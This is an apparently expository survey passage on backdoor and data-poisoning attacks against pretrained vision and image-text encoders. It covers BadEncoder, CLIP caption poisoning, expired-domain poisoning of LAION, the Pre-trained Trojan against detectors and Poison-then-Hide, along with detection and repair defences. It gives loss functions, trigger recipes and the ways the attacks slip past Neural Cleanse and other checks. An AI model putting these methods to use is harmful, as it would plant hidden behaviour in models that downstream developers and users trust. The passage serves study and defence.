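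Write $\varphi$ for the clean encoder, $\varphi'$ for the altered copy, $r$ for the reference picture and $S$ for the unlabelled images. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. For one target class and one reference picture, the three parts of the loss are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} s\big(\varphi'(T(x)),\, \varphi'(r)\big)$$

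$$L_1 = -\,s\big(\varphi'(r),\, \varphi(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} s\big(\varphi'(x),\, \varphi(x)\big)$$

The attacker starts from a copy of the clean encoder and adjusts its weights to minimise $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$. Because of the minus signs, a lower loss means greater similarity.

$L_0$ pulls the features of every triggered image towards those of the reference picture, for instance a truck. On its own, it would allow training to move the truck's features too, perhaps to where no classifier would recognise a truck. $L_1$ prevents this by keeping the reference picture's features close to those from the clean encoder. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, so that models built on the encoder stay accurate.

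Jia and colleagues removed the three parts one at a time to check that each matters. They used an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a new classifier for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. With a clean encoder, the same classifier was 76.14% accurate.

| Part removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| $L_0$ | 76.48 | 9.48 |
| $L_1$ | 75.85 | 59.15 |
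| $L_2$ | 50.08 | 9.09 |

Removing $L_2$ ruins both the accuracy and the attack. Without it, the new classifier doesn't recognise the reference truck, so it doesn't label images with the truck's features "truck" either.

### BadEncoder's results

Jia and colleagues attacked encoders they had trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, an ImageNet encoder released by Google, and CLIP's image encoder. CLIP can also classify images without a trained head, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the sentence whose features are closest to the image's.

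The table gives the share of triggered images that received the target label, first with a clean encoder and then with the backdoored one. SVHN is a set of house-number digits photographed from the street.

| Encoder and classifier | GTSRB (%) | SVHN (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 encoder, trained classifier | 2.79 → 98.64 | 37.53 → 99.14 | 10.38 → 99.73 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder, trained classifier | 5.47 → 98.93 | 32.28 → 99.93 | 10.24 → 99.99 |
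| CLIP, trained classifier | 5.37 → 99.33 | 20.79 → 99.99 | 10.00 → 99.81 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 1.96 → 99.82 | 53.55 → 100.00 | 10.08 → 99.96 |

Jia and colleagues say the starting value for SVHN in the first row is high because the target digit is the most common class in the data. The zero-shot result for SVHN means little, because CLIP classified only 11.73% of the ordinary digits correctly before the attack.

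Clean accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. The main exception was SVHN with the encoders that Jia and colleagues had trained themselves. There the attack raised accuracy by around 10 points, so an owner who compared accuracy before and after would have preferred the backdoored encoder. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for this noisy dataset.

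The unlabelled images did not need to resemble the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 pictures of food, the attack success rate was still between 84.80% and 98.15% on the three tasks. One encoder could also carry three backdoors for three tasks, with success rates of at least 93.35%.

The choice of reference picture mattered much more. One truck picture from the web gave a success rate of 99.73%, but two others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the new classifier did not classify them as trucks. Using all three together gave 99.24%. An attacker who cannot test the victim's classifier can therefore collect several pictures and needs only one of them to work.

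Jia and colleagues also compared BadEncoder with Latent Backdoor, whose attack success rate never exceeded 25% in their tests. They gave Latent Backdoor only one picture of the target, but Yao and colleagues had obtained much better results with one picture on their own tasks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that BadEncoder works better on self-supervised encoders than that it works better in general.

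In all these experiments, the encoder stayed frozen while the new classifier was trained, so the results do not show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning of the encoder. Such fine-tuning considerably weakened the programmable trojan. All the tasks were classification, and Liu and colleagues, who developed the Pre-trained Trojan, found that BadEncoder fails on object detection.

### Poisoning image-text training

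BadEncoder's attacker edits the encoder's weights, whereas the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) can only add examples to the training data. CLIP learns from captioned pictures collected from the web with little or no human review. Its contrastive training matches each picture with its own caption, instead of with an altered copy of the picture, and separates it from the other captions in the batch. The caption therefore serves roughly as a label, which an attacker can falsify.

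To plant a backdoor for "basketball", the attacker searches the dataset for captions containing that word and attaches them to unrelated pictures that carry the trigger. The captions need to vary because training could match a single repeated caption to the pictures by changing the caption's features, and the image encoder might then learn nothing about the trigger. With many different captions, changing the features of the triggered pictures is easier.

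Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million image-caption pairs. When they poisoned 300 pairs, or 0.01%, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the image. Two unrelated images normally had a feature similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78.

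They also reported a different attack, in which only three poisoned pairs made a model misclassify one picture, chosen in advance, 40% of the time. This attack has no trigger and does not affect other pictures.

The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the data. Poisoning 300 pairs had about the same effect whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Larger networks were also easier to attack. A network with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time. Carlini and Terzis measured these trends by the similarity of triggered images, because training enough models to measure the success rate directly would have taken too much compute.

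Classifiers inherited the backdoor less reliably in Carlini and Terzis's attack than in BadEncoder. Sometimes the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not in a new classifier trained on the same encoder's features. Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

### Whether an attacker can poison a web-scale dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can get even 300 images into someone else's dataset by buying expired domain names. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The list stays the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new pictures.

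At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, by buying the domains that host them for no more than $60 a year. The attacker cannot change the captions, but can look for domains whose images already have suitable ones.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so no one received an altered picture.

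To test the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made an image-safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted specific pictures and used no trigger, so they support the claim that such poisoning works at this scale but do not demonstrate a backdoor.

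The purchases and download counts come from the real internet, but researchers ran every successful attack described so far on their own copies. This includes the BadEncoder attacks on Google's encoder and CLIP, which Jia and colleagues call real-world case studies because companies had released those encoders publicly.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. They found no evidence of malicious use, but their copies of LAION-400M dated from 2022 at the latest, and they checked only for poisoning through domains that had changed owner.

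Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with each image's address, so that downloaders can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. However, many images change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M differed from the originals by the researchers' measure, and strict checking would discard all of them.

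### Detecting and cleaning poisoned encoders

Jia and colleagues tested three existing defences against BadEncoder. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger pattern, flags a classifier when its score exceeds 2, so it missed all three backdoored classifiers, which scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25. The trigger covered almost a tenth of each image, which may have helped to hide it. MNTD, which is trained on hundreds of clean models and hundreds of backdoored ones to tell them apart, did no better than guessing on the classifiers. An adapted version was right 52% of the time on encoders, but the test included only six.

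PatchGuard limits how much any small patch can influence a model's prediction. It only reduced BadEncoder's success rate to between 46% and 60%, and it could not guarantee a correct prediction for any test image.

Later methods examine the encoder itself or its training data. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes DECREE as the first to test whether an encoder contains a backdoor. DECREE uses some of the training data to reconstruct a possible trigger, then judges the encoder by the trigger's size. ASSET looks for poisoned training images by how they respond to training, and BYE by where the network's attention falls. CleanCLIP tries to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP on clean data, although the BadCLIP attack exposed its limits. *BackdoorIDS* argues that these methods rely too heavily on training data to suit someone who has only the downloaded encoder.

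A defender also needs to know which part of the system to examine. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of backdoors in CLIP, swapped clean and poisoned encoders. BadEncoder's exposure score was 0.9998 with the poisoned image encoder and 0.0988 with a clean one, and changing the text encoder made no difference. Contrastive data poisoning gave almost the same scores. Replacing the image encoder would therefore remove either backdoor, if the developer has a clean one. A third attack, BadTextTower, depended entirely on the text encoder, so inspecting only the image encoder would miss it.

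An attacker can plant a backdoor without altering either of CLIP's encoders, so scanning the encoders won't detect it. Developers can adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which learns only the prompts that describe the classes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a developer who pays an outside company to do this. A second attack named BadCLIP plants its backdoor during prompt tuning and succeeds more than 99% of the time. Methods that reconstruct a trigger sometimes find a universal adversarial pattern instead and report a backdoor in a clean model.

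## The Pre-trained Trojan attack on detection and segmentation

BadEncoder and the attacks before it carry a backdoor from one classification task to another, whereas the Pre-trained Trojan carries one from an image classifier into object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and instance segmentation models, which also mark the object's pixels. Liu and colleagues, who believe it is the first attack to do this, released a preprint in December 2023. The *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the work in June 2025, with a link to the code. The figures below come from the preprint.

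*BadDet+* (2026) lists four goals from earlier work on attacking detectors: making an object appear that isn't there, mislabelling one object, mislabelling every object in the scene, and making an object disappear. Liu and colleagues chose the first. Wherever the attacker puts the trigger, the detector should draw a box around it and label it with the target class, which is "banana" in most of the experiments. For segmentation, the model should also assign the trigger's pixels to that class.

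They argue that the four goals differ only in the loss function, so testing one is enough. That is doubtful for an attacker who takes no part in the detector's training. Creating a false banana requires the backbone to produce banana features at the trigger, whereas hiding a stop sign would require it to make the sign look like background. The experiments do not show that a poisoned classifier can pass this second behaviour on to a detector.

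### Why a classifier's backdoor fails in a detector

Detectors readily learn backdoors when their own training data is poisoned. The BadNets traffic-sign network was a detector, and *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attacked both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, which has no separate step for proposing regions. A detector can also inherit a backdoor from another detector. In a *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) case study, a user downloaded a backdoored detector and retrained it to recognise two more kinds of object, and the backdoor largely survived.

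Backdoors are harder to transfer from a classifier to a detector. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of ImageNet with the BadNets patch, a classifier trained on it gave the attacker's label to 99.99% of triggered images, but a detector built on the same backbone did so only 0.03% of the time.

They give two reasons. The first is that a classifier and a detector rely on different high-level features, so the new head may not use what the backbone learned about the trigger for the old task. The second is that ordinary poisoning always places the trigger on top of a photograph, so the network learns to link the combination of trigger and background to the label, and links the trigger alone only weakly. This doesn't matter for a classifier, which uses the whole picture, but a detector classifies regions, and the relevant region contains little except the trigger.

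The networks' structure suggests how this can happen. ResNet-50, the backbone in most of the experiments, turns a standard 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with its own list of features. The classifier averages the 49 cells and labels the average. Training can therefore satisfy the attacker's rule by letting the trigger shift many cells a little, as long as the classifier labels their average a banana. A detector's head uses only the cells in the region it is classifying, so it detects nothing under the trigger if the cells there don't resemble a banana by themselves.

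### A trigger with the target's texture

To get past the first obstacle, the attack builds its trigger from features that almost any vision task needs. Earlier research had found that image networks depend heavily on texture, and that they still perform well on pictures cut into patches and shuffled, as long as the texture within each patch is intact. A backbone's early layers detect such textures regardless of the task its head performs. Liu and colleagues therefore give the trigger the texture of the target class.

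They do this with style transfer, a technique known for redrawing photographs to look like paintings. It takes shapes from a content image, here an arbitrary picture such as Hello Kitty, and colour and texture from style images, here 40 photographs of the target class. If the target class is banana, the result is a cartoon cat with the colour and texture of a banana.

The method needs a measure of texture that ignores where things are. It feeds an image into a network already trained on photographs and reads the activity at some layer. Write $F_{h,w,c}$ for the activity of feature $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$, with $C$ features on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together:

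$$G_{c,c'}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{h,w} F_{h,w,c}(x)\,F_{h,w,c'}(x)$$

Suppose there are only two features, "yellow" and "smooth", and four positions. If both are active at the first two positions and inactive at the others, the entry for the pair is $(1+1)/(2\times 4) = 0.25$. If both move to the last two positions, the entry stays at 0.25, because the yellow parts are still the smooth parts. If only "smooth" moves, the entry falls to 0. The matrix therefore records that bananas are smooth where they are yellow, but does not record their outline.

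The style loss compares the trigger $T$ with $K$ style images $x_i^s$, and the content loss compares it with the content image $x^c$:

$$L_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\|G(T)-G(x_i^s)\big\|_F^2$$

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{CHW}\big\|F(T)-F(x^c)\big\|_2^2$$

The double bars with a subscript $F$ mean the sum of squared differences over all entries of the matrix, and the attack adds up the style loss over several layers. The content loss uses a later layer, whose features describe overall structure more than fine detail. A generator network learns to produce triggers that minimise

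$$L_{\text{content}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{style}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between cat and banana. For the features, Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, an older network that differs from all the backbones they attacked. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which architecture the victim will use.

### Training on the trigger alone

The Pre-trained Trojan addresses the second obstacle by removing the background. It replaces the ordinary photograph $x$ in the BadNets mask formula, $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$, with a blank white picture. The attacker randomly resizes the trigger and the white picture, places the trigger on the picture at a random position, and labels the result "banana". With nothing else in the image, the network can fit the label only by learning something about the trigger. The random sizes and positions prepare the network for detection, where objects can appear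 anywhere and at any scale.

The attacker adds 1,300 of these images to ImageNet, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and does not need to control the training. As with the Blended attack on faces, the target class is poisoned much more heavily than the overall rate suggests. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class also makes up 0.1% of the data. About half the pictures labelled "banana" would show a patterned cartoon on a white background. Anyone who browsed the class would notice, but the developers who download the backbone never see those pictures.

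### Results on detection and segmentation

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the poisoned ImageNet, froze it, and attached the head of a Faster R-CNN detector. They trained the head on clean data, using 10% of the images available for the new task. At test time they placed a trigger of 80 by 80 pixels, about 3.5% of the picture, at a random position.

The next table compares the attack with seven older ones on ImageNet, which also has boxes marked around its objects. Two of the seven have not been described yet. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and ADBA is designed to survive distillation. For attacks that Liu and colleagues ran at several poisoning rates, the table gives results at a rate where detection success was highest.

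| Attack | Poisoning rate (%) | Success in classification (%) | Success in detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10 | 99.99 | 0.03 |
| Blended | 10 | 99.99 | 9.37 |
| SIG | 0.1 | 99.83 | 1.32 |
| SSBA | 10 | 99.99 | 0.00 |
| ADBA | – | 98.80 | 1.78 |
| Input-aware | 10 | 96.67 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 10 | 96.44 | 0.00 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 0.1 | 100.00 | 88.20 |

All of the older attacks work on the classifier but have almost no effect on the detector. The comparison is fairest for BadNets, because it also uses a patch. Blended, SIG and WaNet alter the whole picture, so a false box has no particular spot to surround, and they were not designed to produce one.

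The attack reduced normal performance only slightly. Clean accuracy fell from 77.70% to 76.93%. Detectors are usually measured by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model finds the real objects and lower when it produces false or badly placed boxes. mAP fell from 54.76% to 53.72%, about as much as with BadNets.

A developer is more likely to train the detector on a different dataset. Liu and colleagues tested this case with COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They also tested segmentation with Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object. They poisoned a separate backbone for each target class.

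| Target class | Detection success on COCO (%) | Segmentation success on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 99.00 | 99.60 |
| Umbrella | 93.80 | 90.90 |
| Orange | 87.50 | 91.40 |
| Zebra | 86.64 | 88.90 |

The best older attack reached 6.90% in detection and 3.35% in segmentation. Detection quality on clean COCO images was unchanged, while segmentation lost 1.6 to 2 points of mAP.

The banana trigger worked better on COCO than on ImageNet, even though the backbone learned the backdoor from ImageNet. This may be because COCO has only 80 classes, so there are fewer other labels that a yellowish patch could match. If so, this suggests that the trigger's resemblance to a banana contributes to the result.

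### The attack on self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the attacker can't label trigger images "banana". To attack a self-supervised encoder, Liu and colleagues took Google's ImageNet encoder, which Jia and colleagues had also attacked with BadEncoder, and fine-tuned it with two parts of BadEncoder's loss. $L_0$ pulls the features of trigger images towards those of reference pictures, and $L_2$ preserves the features of ordinary images.

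The attack again uses trigger images with blank backgrounds, and it replaces BadEncoder's few reference pictures with 40 photographs of the target class. The ordinary images came from the downstream task's training set, which a real attacker might not have.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Success in classification (%) | Detection mAP on COCO (%) | Success in detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
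| Clean | 67.76 | – | 46.63 | – |
| BadEncoder | 62.95 | 73.71 | 48.80 | 0.40 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 65.76 | 98.38 | 51.23 | 37.60 |

The Pre-trained Trojan's backdoor works in the detector, unlike BadEncoder's, but it succeeds less than half as often as it did with a supervised backbone. Both attacks improved detection on clean images, and the Pre-trained Trojan's encoder had the highest mAP of the three, so a developer choosing by mAP would have picked it.

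### Which parts of the attack matter

The most informative of the further experiments changed only the background of the poisoned training images and kept the banana-textured trigger.

| Background of the poisoned images | Success in detection (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 20.35 |
| Grey | 66.21 |
| Black | 70.21 |
| White | 88.20 |

Removing the photographs accounts for most of the attack's success, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts. Their explanation fits less well with the gaps between white, black and grey backgrounds. If the network had learned a rule about the trigger alone, the colour around it should hardly matter, yet it makes a difference of about 20 points. The rule evidently still depends partly on the trigger's surroundings.

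Texture also matters. With zebra as the target, the attack's success rate on detection rose from 14.80% with 5 style images to 41.70% with 10, 65.10% with 20 and 91.40% with 40, then levelled off. The attack success rate on the classifier was 100% in all of these runs, so testing only the classifier would not have shown how well each backdoor would transfer to the detector.

Neither remedy is enough on its own. The textured trigger on ordinary photographs gave 20.35%, and a weakly textured trigger on white gave 14.80%, although the two figures come from different target classes.

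The attack's success depended on the balance between content and style. It was 34.62% with $\alpha = 10^4$, 88.42% with $10^5$ and 23.91% with $10^6$. Liu and colleagues suspect that too much style makes the trigger so similar to the target class that the network has nothing new to learn from it. That would fit how training works, since a picture the network already recognises barely changes its weights.

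Trigger size limits the attack in practice. The attack succeeded 42.10% of the time with a trigger of 40 by 40 pixels and 67.34% of the time with one of 60 by 60, but enlarging the trigger from 80 by 80 to 100 by 100 added less than two percentage points. The choice of cartoon made little difference, with success above 79% for Hello Kitty, Pikachu, Doraemon and a flower. People would see these patches at once, so the attack depends on nobody recognising them as triggers.

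### Larger models and 3D detection

Liu and colleagues also attacked two vision transformers, ViTAEv2-B with 0.1 billion weights and ViTAEv2-H with 0.6 billion. Training these from scratch required too much computation, so they fine-tuned the public versions at a low learning rate with the first layers frozen. The poisoned images amounted to 0.02% of ImageNet, or roughly 260. In COCO detectors built on these backbones, the trigger made the detector report a banana that wasn't there 52.90% of the time with the smaller model and 55.60% with the larger.

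The attack reduced performance more than before. The smaller model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.71% to 80.76%, and its detection mAP from 54.60% to 50.10%. A developer who compared the downloaded model's accuracy with the figure its original publisher had announced would see a shortfall of about four points. Liu and colleagues give no clean figures for the larger model, but its accuracy after the attack was 78.18%, lower than the smaller model's, so it may have lost more.

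The second case study, on driving, uses SMOKE and ImVoxelNet, detectors that estimate the 3D positions of cars from a single camera. Liu and colleagues poisoned backbones with "car" as the target class and trained the two detectors on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in traffic. The trigger produced a false car 11.86% of the time with SMOKE and 10.40% with ImVoxelNet. On clean scenes of moderate difficulty, average precision fell from 13.97 to 11.96 for SMOKE and from 18.16 to 15.22 for ImVoxelNet, a loss of about 15% in each case.

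So the attack is much weaker in 3D detection and easier to notice. A phantom car in one frame out of nine could still matter if a vehicle brakes for it. Liu and colleagues write that triggers stuck on walls or road signs reveal the attack's potential in the real world, but this goes further than their evidence, because KITTI is a set of recordings. *BadDet+* cites work by Doan and colleagues (2024) showing that synthetic triggers for detectors carry over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs.

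### How much of the effect is a backdoor

A detector with a clean backbone might mistake a patch with the texture of a banana for a banana, in which case some of the false boxes would appear even without poisoning. Showing the trigger to such a detector would test this, but Liu and colleagues leave the attack success rate of the clean models blank in their main results on ImageNet and COCO.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a programme on finding backdoors, notes that some patches fool unpoisoned detectors more than 50% of the time, which makes it hard to decide whether a detector has a backdoor. Those are adversarial patches, computed to fool a model, whereas the Trojan's texture comes from a separate network and is not tuned to the victim's detector. Still, a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a detector has a backdoor.

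The case studies do include clean controls. Both 3D detectors with clean backbones had an attack success rate of 0.00%. The clean ViTAEv2-B had a rate of 0.70% in detection, compared with 52.90% after poisoning. The attack therefore caused almost all the false boxes in these models.

In classification, the attack has a 100% success rate on the same clean ViTAEv2-B. If that figure is correct, the unpoisoned classifier labelled every image with the trigger as a banana, so the 100% for the poisoned version is not evidence of a backdoor. The trigger's resemblance to a banana seems to be enough to fool that classifier while hardly affecting the detector.

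For ResNet-50, which produced the headline figures, the background experiment offers an indirect control. All four versions used the same trigger, so it looked equally like a banana in each. With ordinary photographs as the background, the trigger succeeded 20.35% of the time. That network was also trained with the trigger labelled "banana", which is very unlikely to have made it less likely to classify the trigger as a banana. Resemblance alone should therefore account for about 20 points at most, and the way the attacker trained the network for the other 68. This applies to only one target class on one dataset. Zebra stripes are a more distinctive texture than banana skin, and there is no comparable test for zebras, umbrellas and oranges on COCO.

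### Fine-tuning the backbone

All the main results come from detectors whose backbone stayed frozen while the head was trained. Liu and colleagues took the ImageNet detector, which had an attack success rate of 88.20%, and also fine-tuned the last one, two or three of the five stages in its ResNet-50 backbone. They used clean data and two learning rates. After six passes through the data, the attack success rate was below 20%.

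Performance on clean images improved at the same time. They suggest that the neurons responsible for the backdoor overlap with those used to recognise ordinary objects, so improving object recognition disturbs the backdoor. The programmable trojan of Ji, Liu and colleagues behaved in the same way.

Liu and colleagues observe that the remaining 10% to 20% is still more than most older attacks achieve with a frozen backbone. But resemblance alone might produce as much, so it is unclear whether any backdoor is left. They also say that fully fine-tuning the backbone removes the backdoor. Their experiment suggests this but doesn't test it, because the first two stages stayed frozen throughout, and those stages detect simple features such as texture, which the trigger relies on.

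Whether the attack is practical therefore depends on how much of the model developers fine-tune. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes users who only have the computing power to fine-tune the last few layers, and they would be exposed. But Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) say in *Poison-then-Hide* that fine-tuning the whole model remains common for moderately sized vision encoders and in specialised fields.

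### A backdoor that survives full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* is an attack on developers who do retrain everything. Earlier attacks usually fail against them. Latent Backdoor's success rate, for instance, drops from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers. The new attack assumes that the attacker can guess what kind of task the victim has and collect a small set of similar pictures. It then takes three steps:

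1. Fine-tune several copies of the clean encoder on those pictures, to imitate what victims will do. Compute a faint trigger that makes all the copies choose the target class but leaves the original encoder unaffected.
2. Train the encoder on the pictures with and without the trigger, so that it learns the victim's task and the backdoor together.
3. Train it further until the trigger no longer works, then publish it.

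For the third step, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\; 2 + z_t - \max_{k\neq t} z_k\Big)$$

where $z_t$ is the score of the target class on a triggered image and $z_k$ the score of class $k$. The penalty is zero once some other class leads the target by at least 2. This suppresses the backdoor but leaves much of what the network learned in place, and the victim's own clean fine-tuning brings it back. In a test with aerial photographs and "parking lot" as the target class, a ResNet-50 encoder had an attack success rate of 0.01% on release and 87.05% after the victim had fine-tuned it.

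Jin and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the flip rate, which counts an image only if the trigger changes the model's prediction from another class to the target class. On tissue slides with two classes, tumour and no tumour, Latent Backdoor scored 57.02% by the ordinary formula and 1.89% by the flip rate. Most of its apparent successes were slides that the model would have labelled "no tumour" even without the trigger.

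The next table gives flip rates for a harder test, in which the attacker had aerial photographs from one dataset and the victim fine-tuned on another. DINOv2 is a self-supervised vision encoder.

| Encoder | Poison-then-Hide (%) | Best earlier targeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.46 | 17.93 |
| CLIP | 48.91 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2 | 39.74 | 5.29 |

The task the attacker prepares for still has to be close to the victim's. When the attacker prepared for house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate was 0.04%, though both tasks have the same ten classes. All the tasks were also classification tasks. Poison-then-Hide withstands full fine-tuning, but the attacker has to foresee the victim's task. The Pre-trained Trojan transfers from classification to detection but mostly depends on a frozen backbone. Neither set of experiments combines the two attacks.

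The attack's first step computes a trigger that fools copies of the encoder fine-tuned on clean data, so the trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation before any poisoning takes place. The main tables do not report its success rate on a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. That rate cannot be inferred from the flip rate, which compares an image with and without the trigger on the same model. Jin and colleagues show that triggers of other designs work after poisoning but lose most of their effect when the victim fine-tunes the encoder. The computed trigger is therefore essential, but it remains unclear how much the poisoned weights contribute to the attack's success.

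Other attackers have extended cross-task attacks beyond detection. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) plants a backdoor in the encoder of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. Any image with the trigger is meant to make the model describe something the attacker chose. The trigger is meant to be invisible, and the attacker doesn't know the language model or the questions people will ask. Liu and colleagues had named vision-language models as a next step for their attack.

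### Finding the backdoor

Liu and colleagues tested whether three existing methods would detect the Pre-trained Trojan in a ResNet-50 classifier with 0.1% poisoning. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, examine the model. Neural Cleanse again flags a model if its index is above 2. AEVA uses only the model's responses to queries. It looks for an unusual peak in the adversarial changes that lead to each class, and flags a model if its index is above 4.

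| Classifier | Neural Cleanse index | AEVA index for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.638 | −0.651 |
| BadNets | 2.152 | 4.568 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 1.927 | −0.653 |

AEVA and Neural Cleanse both detect BadNets and miss the Pre-trained Trojan, but by very different margins. AEVA does not distinguish the poisoned classifier from a clean one. Under Neural Cleanse, the poisoned classifier scores closer to BadNets than to the clean model and falls short of the detection threshold by 0.073. Because the comparison uses only one model of each kind, another training run could easily reverse the Neural Cleanse result.

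The remaining method, TeCo, examines incoming images. It corrupts each one in several ways, such as blurring, and records how severe each kind of corruption must be before the predicted label changes. If those levels vary widely, it flags the image as likely to contain a trigger. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,300 clean and 1,300 triggered images and measured its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. TeCo reached 0.93 for BadNets and 0.76 for the Pre-trained Trojan, so it detects the Pre-trained Trojan less reliably but still much better than guessing.

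These tests cover only the classifier. A developer could run them on the downloaded model before building a detector on it, if the model comes with its original classification head. None of them shows whether a backdoor could be found in the finished detector, and TeCo works only for classification. *BackdoorIDS* is less restricted because it needs only the suspect encoder to check incoming images, and it works for image captioning as well as classification.

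Newer defences deal with detectors directly but focus on attacks with other goals. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it discards duplicates. They found that a backdoor shifts how often each class appears among these candidates, compared with its frequency in the training data, even when no image contains a trigger. Their scanner, DistScan, beat the best applicable alternative by an average of 27.32 percentage points in accuracy. The attacks in those tests use one trigger to disturb every object in the scene. A Pre-trained Trojan detector learns its classes from clean data on top of a poisoned backbone, and it is an open question whether the same shift would appear there.

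Repair has a similar gap. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a compromised detector and a small set of clean images. The method picks a real object, computes a change to the pixels inside its box that makes the detector mislabel or miss it, and then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change. Such changes tend to exploit a weakness in the backdoored model, so the training also weakens the backdoor. But every change lies inside a real object's box, and a trigger that makes the detector report a banana on an empty wall involves no real object. The paper expressly excludes such attacks.

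*BadDet+* gives a reason for caution about published attacks on detectors. It reports that earlier data-poisoning attacks were much less effective in a re-test than first reported. Methods for making objects disappear were unreliable even at extreme poisoning rates, and the original BadDet often left the correct box in place beside the false one. Those attacks poison the detector's own training data and pursue different goals, so the finding is not direct evidence against the Pre-trained Trojan. It does strengthen the case for an independent test of the 88.20% result, ideally one that includes a clean backbone and lets all five stages learn.

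## Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning as repairs of a trained model

Neural Cleanse can be used to detect backdoors in a trained classifier and to remove them. The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse narrowly failed to detect the Pre-trained Trojan.

### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

It normally takes a large change to the images to make a classifier label every cat, ship and frog "aeroplane". If the model has a backdoor for "aeroplane", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect backdoors. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the method finds the smallest effective pattern for each class and checks whether one is unusually small.

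The search uses the same mask formula as BadNets. For a class $c$, it adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\, c\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the clean images to class $c$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern shrinks but still causes the model to assign more than 99% of the images to class $c$.

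Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives patterns of size 60, 62, 58, 61, 59, 63, 57, 60, 61 and 12. The median is 60. The distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 1 and 48, and their median is 1.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 2.22. The anomaly index of the last class is then

$$\frac{|12-60|}{1.4826\times 1.5}\approx 21.6$$

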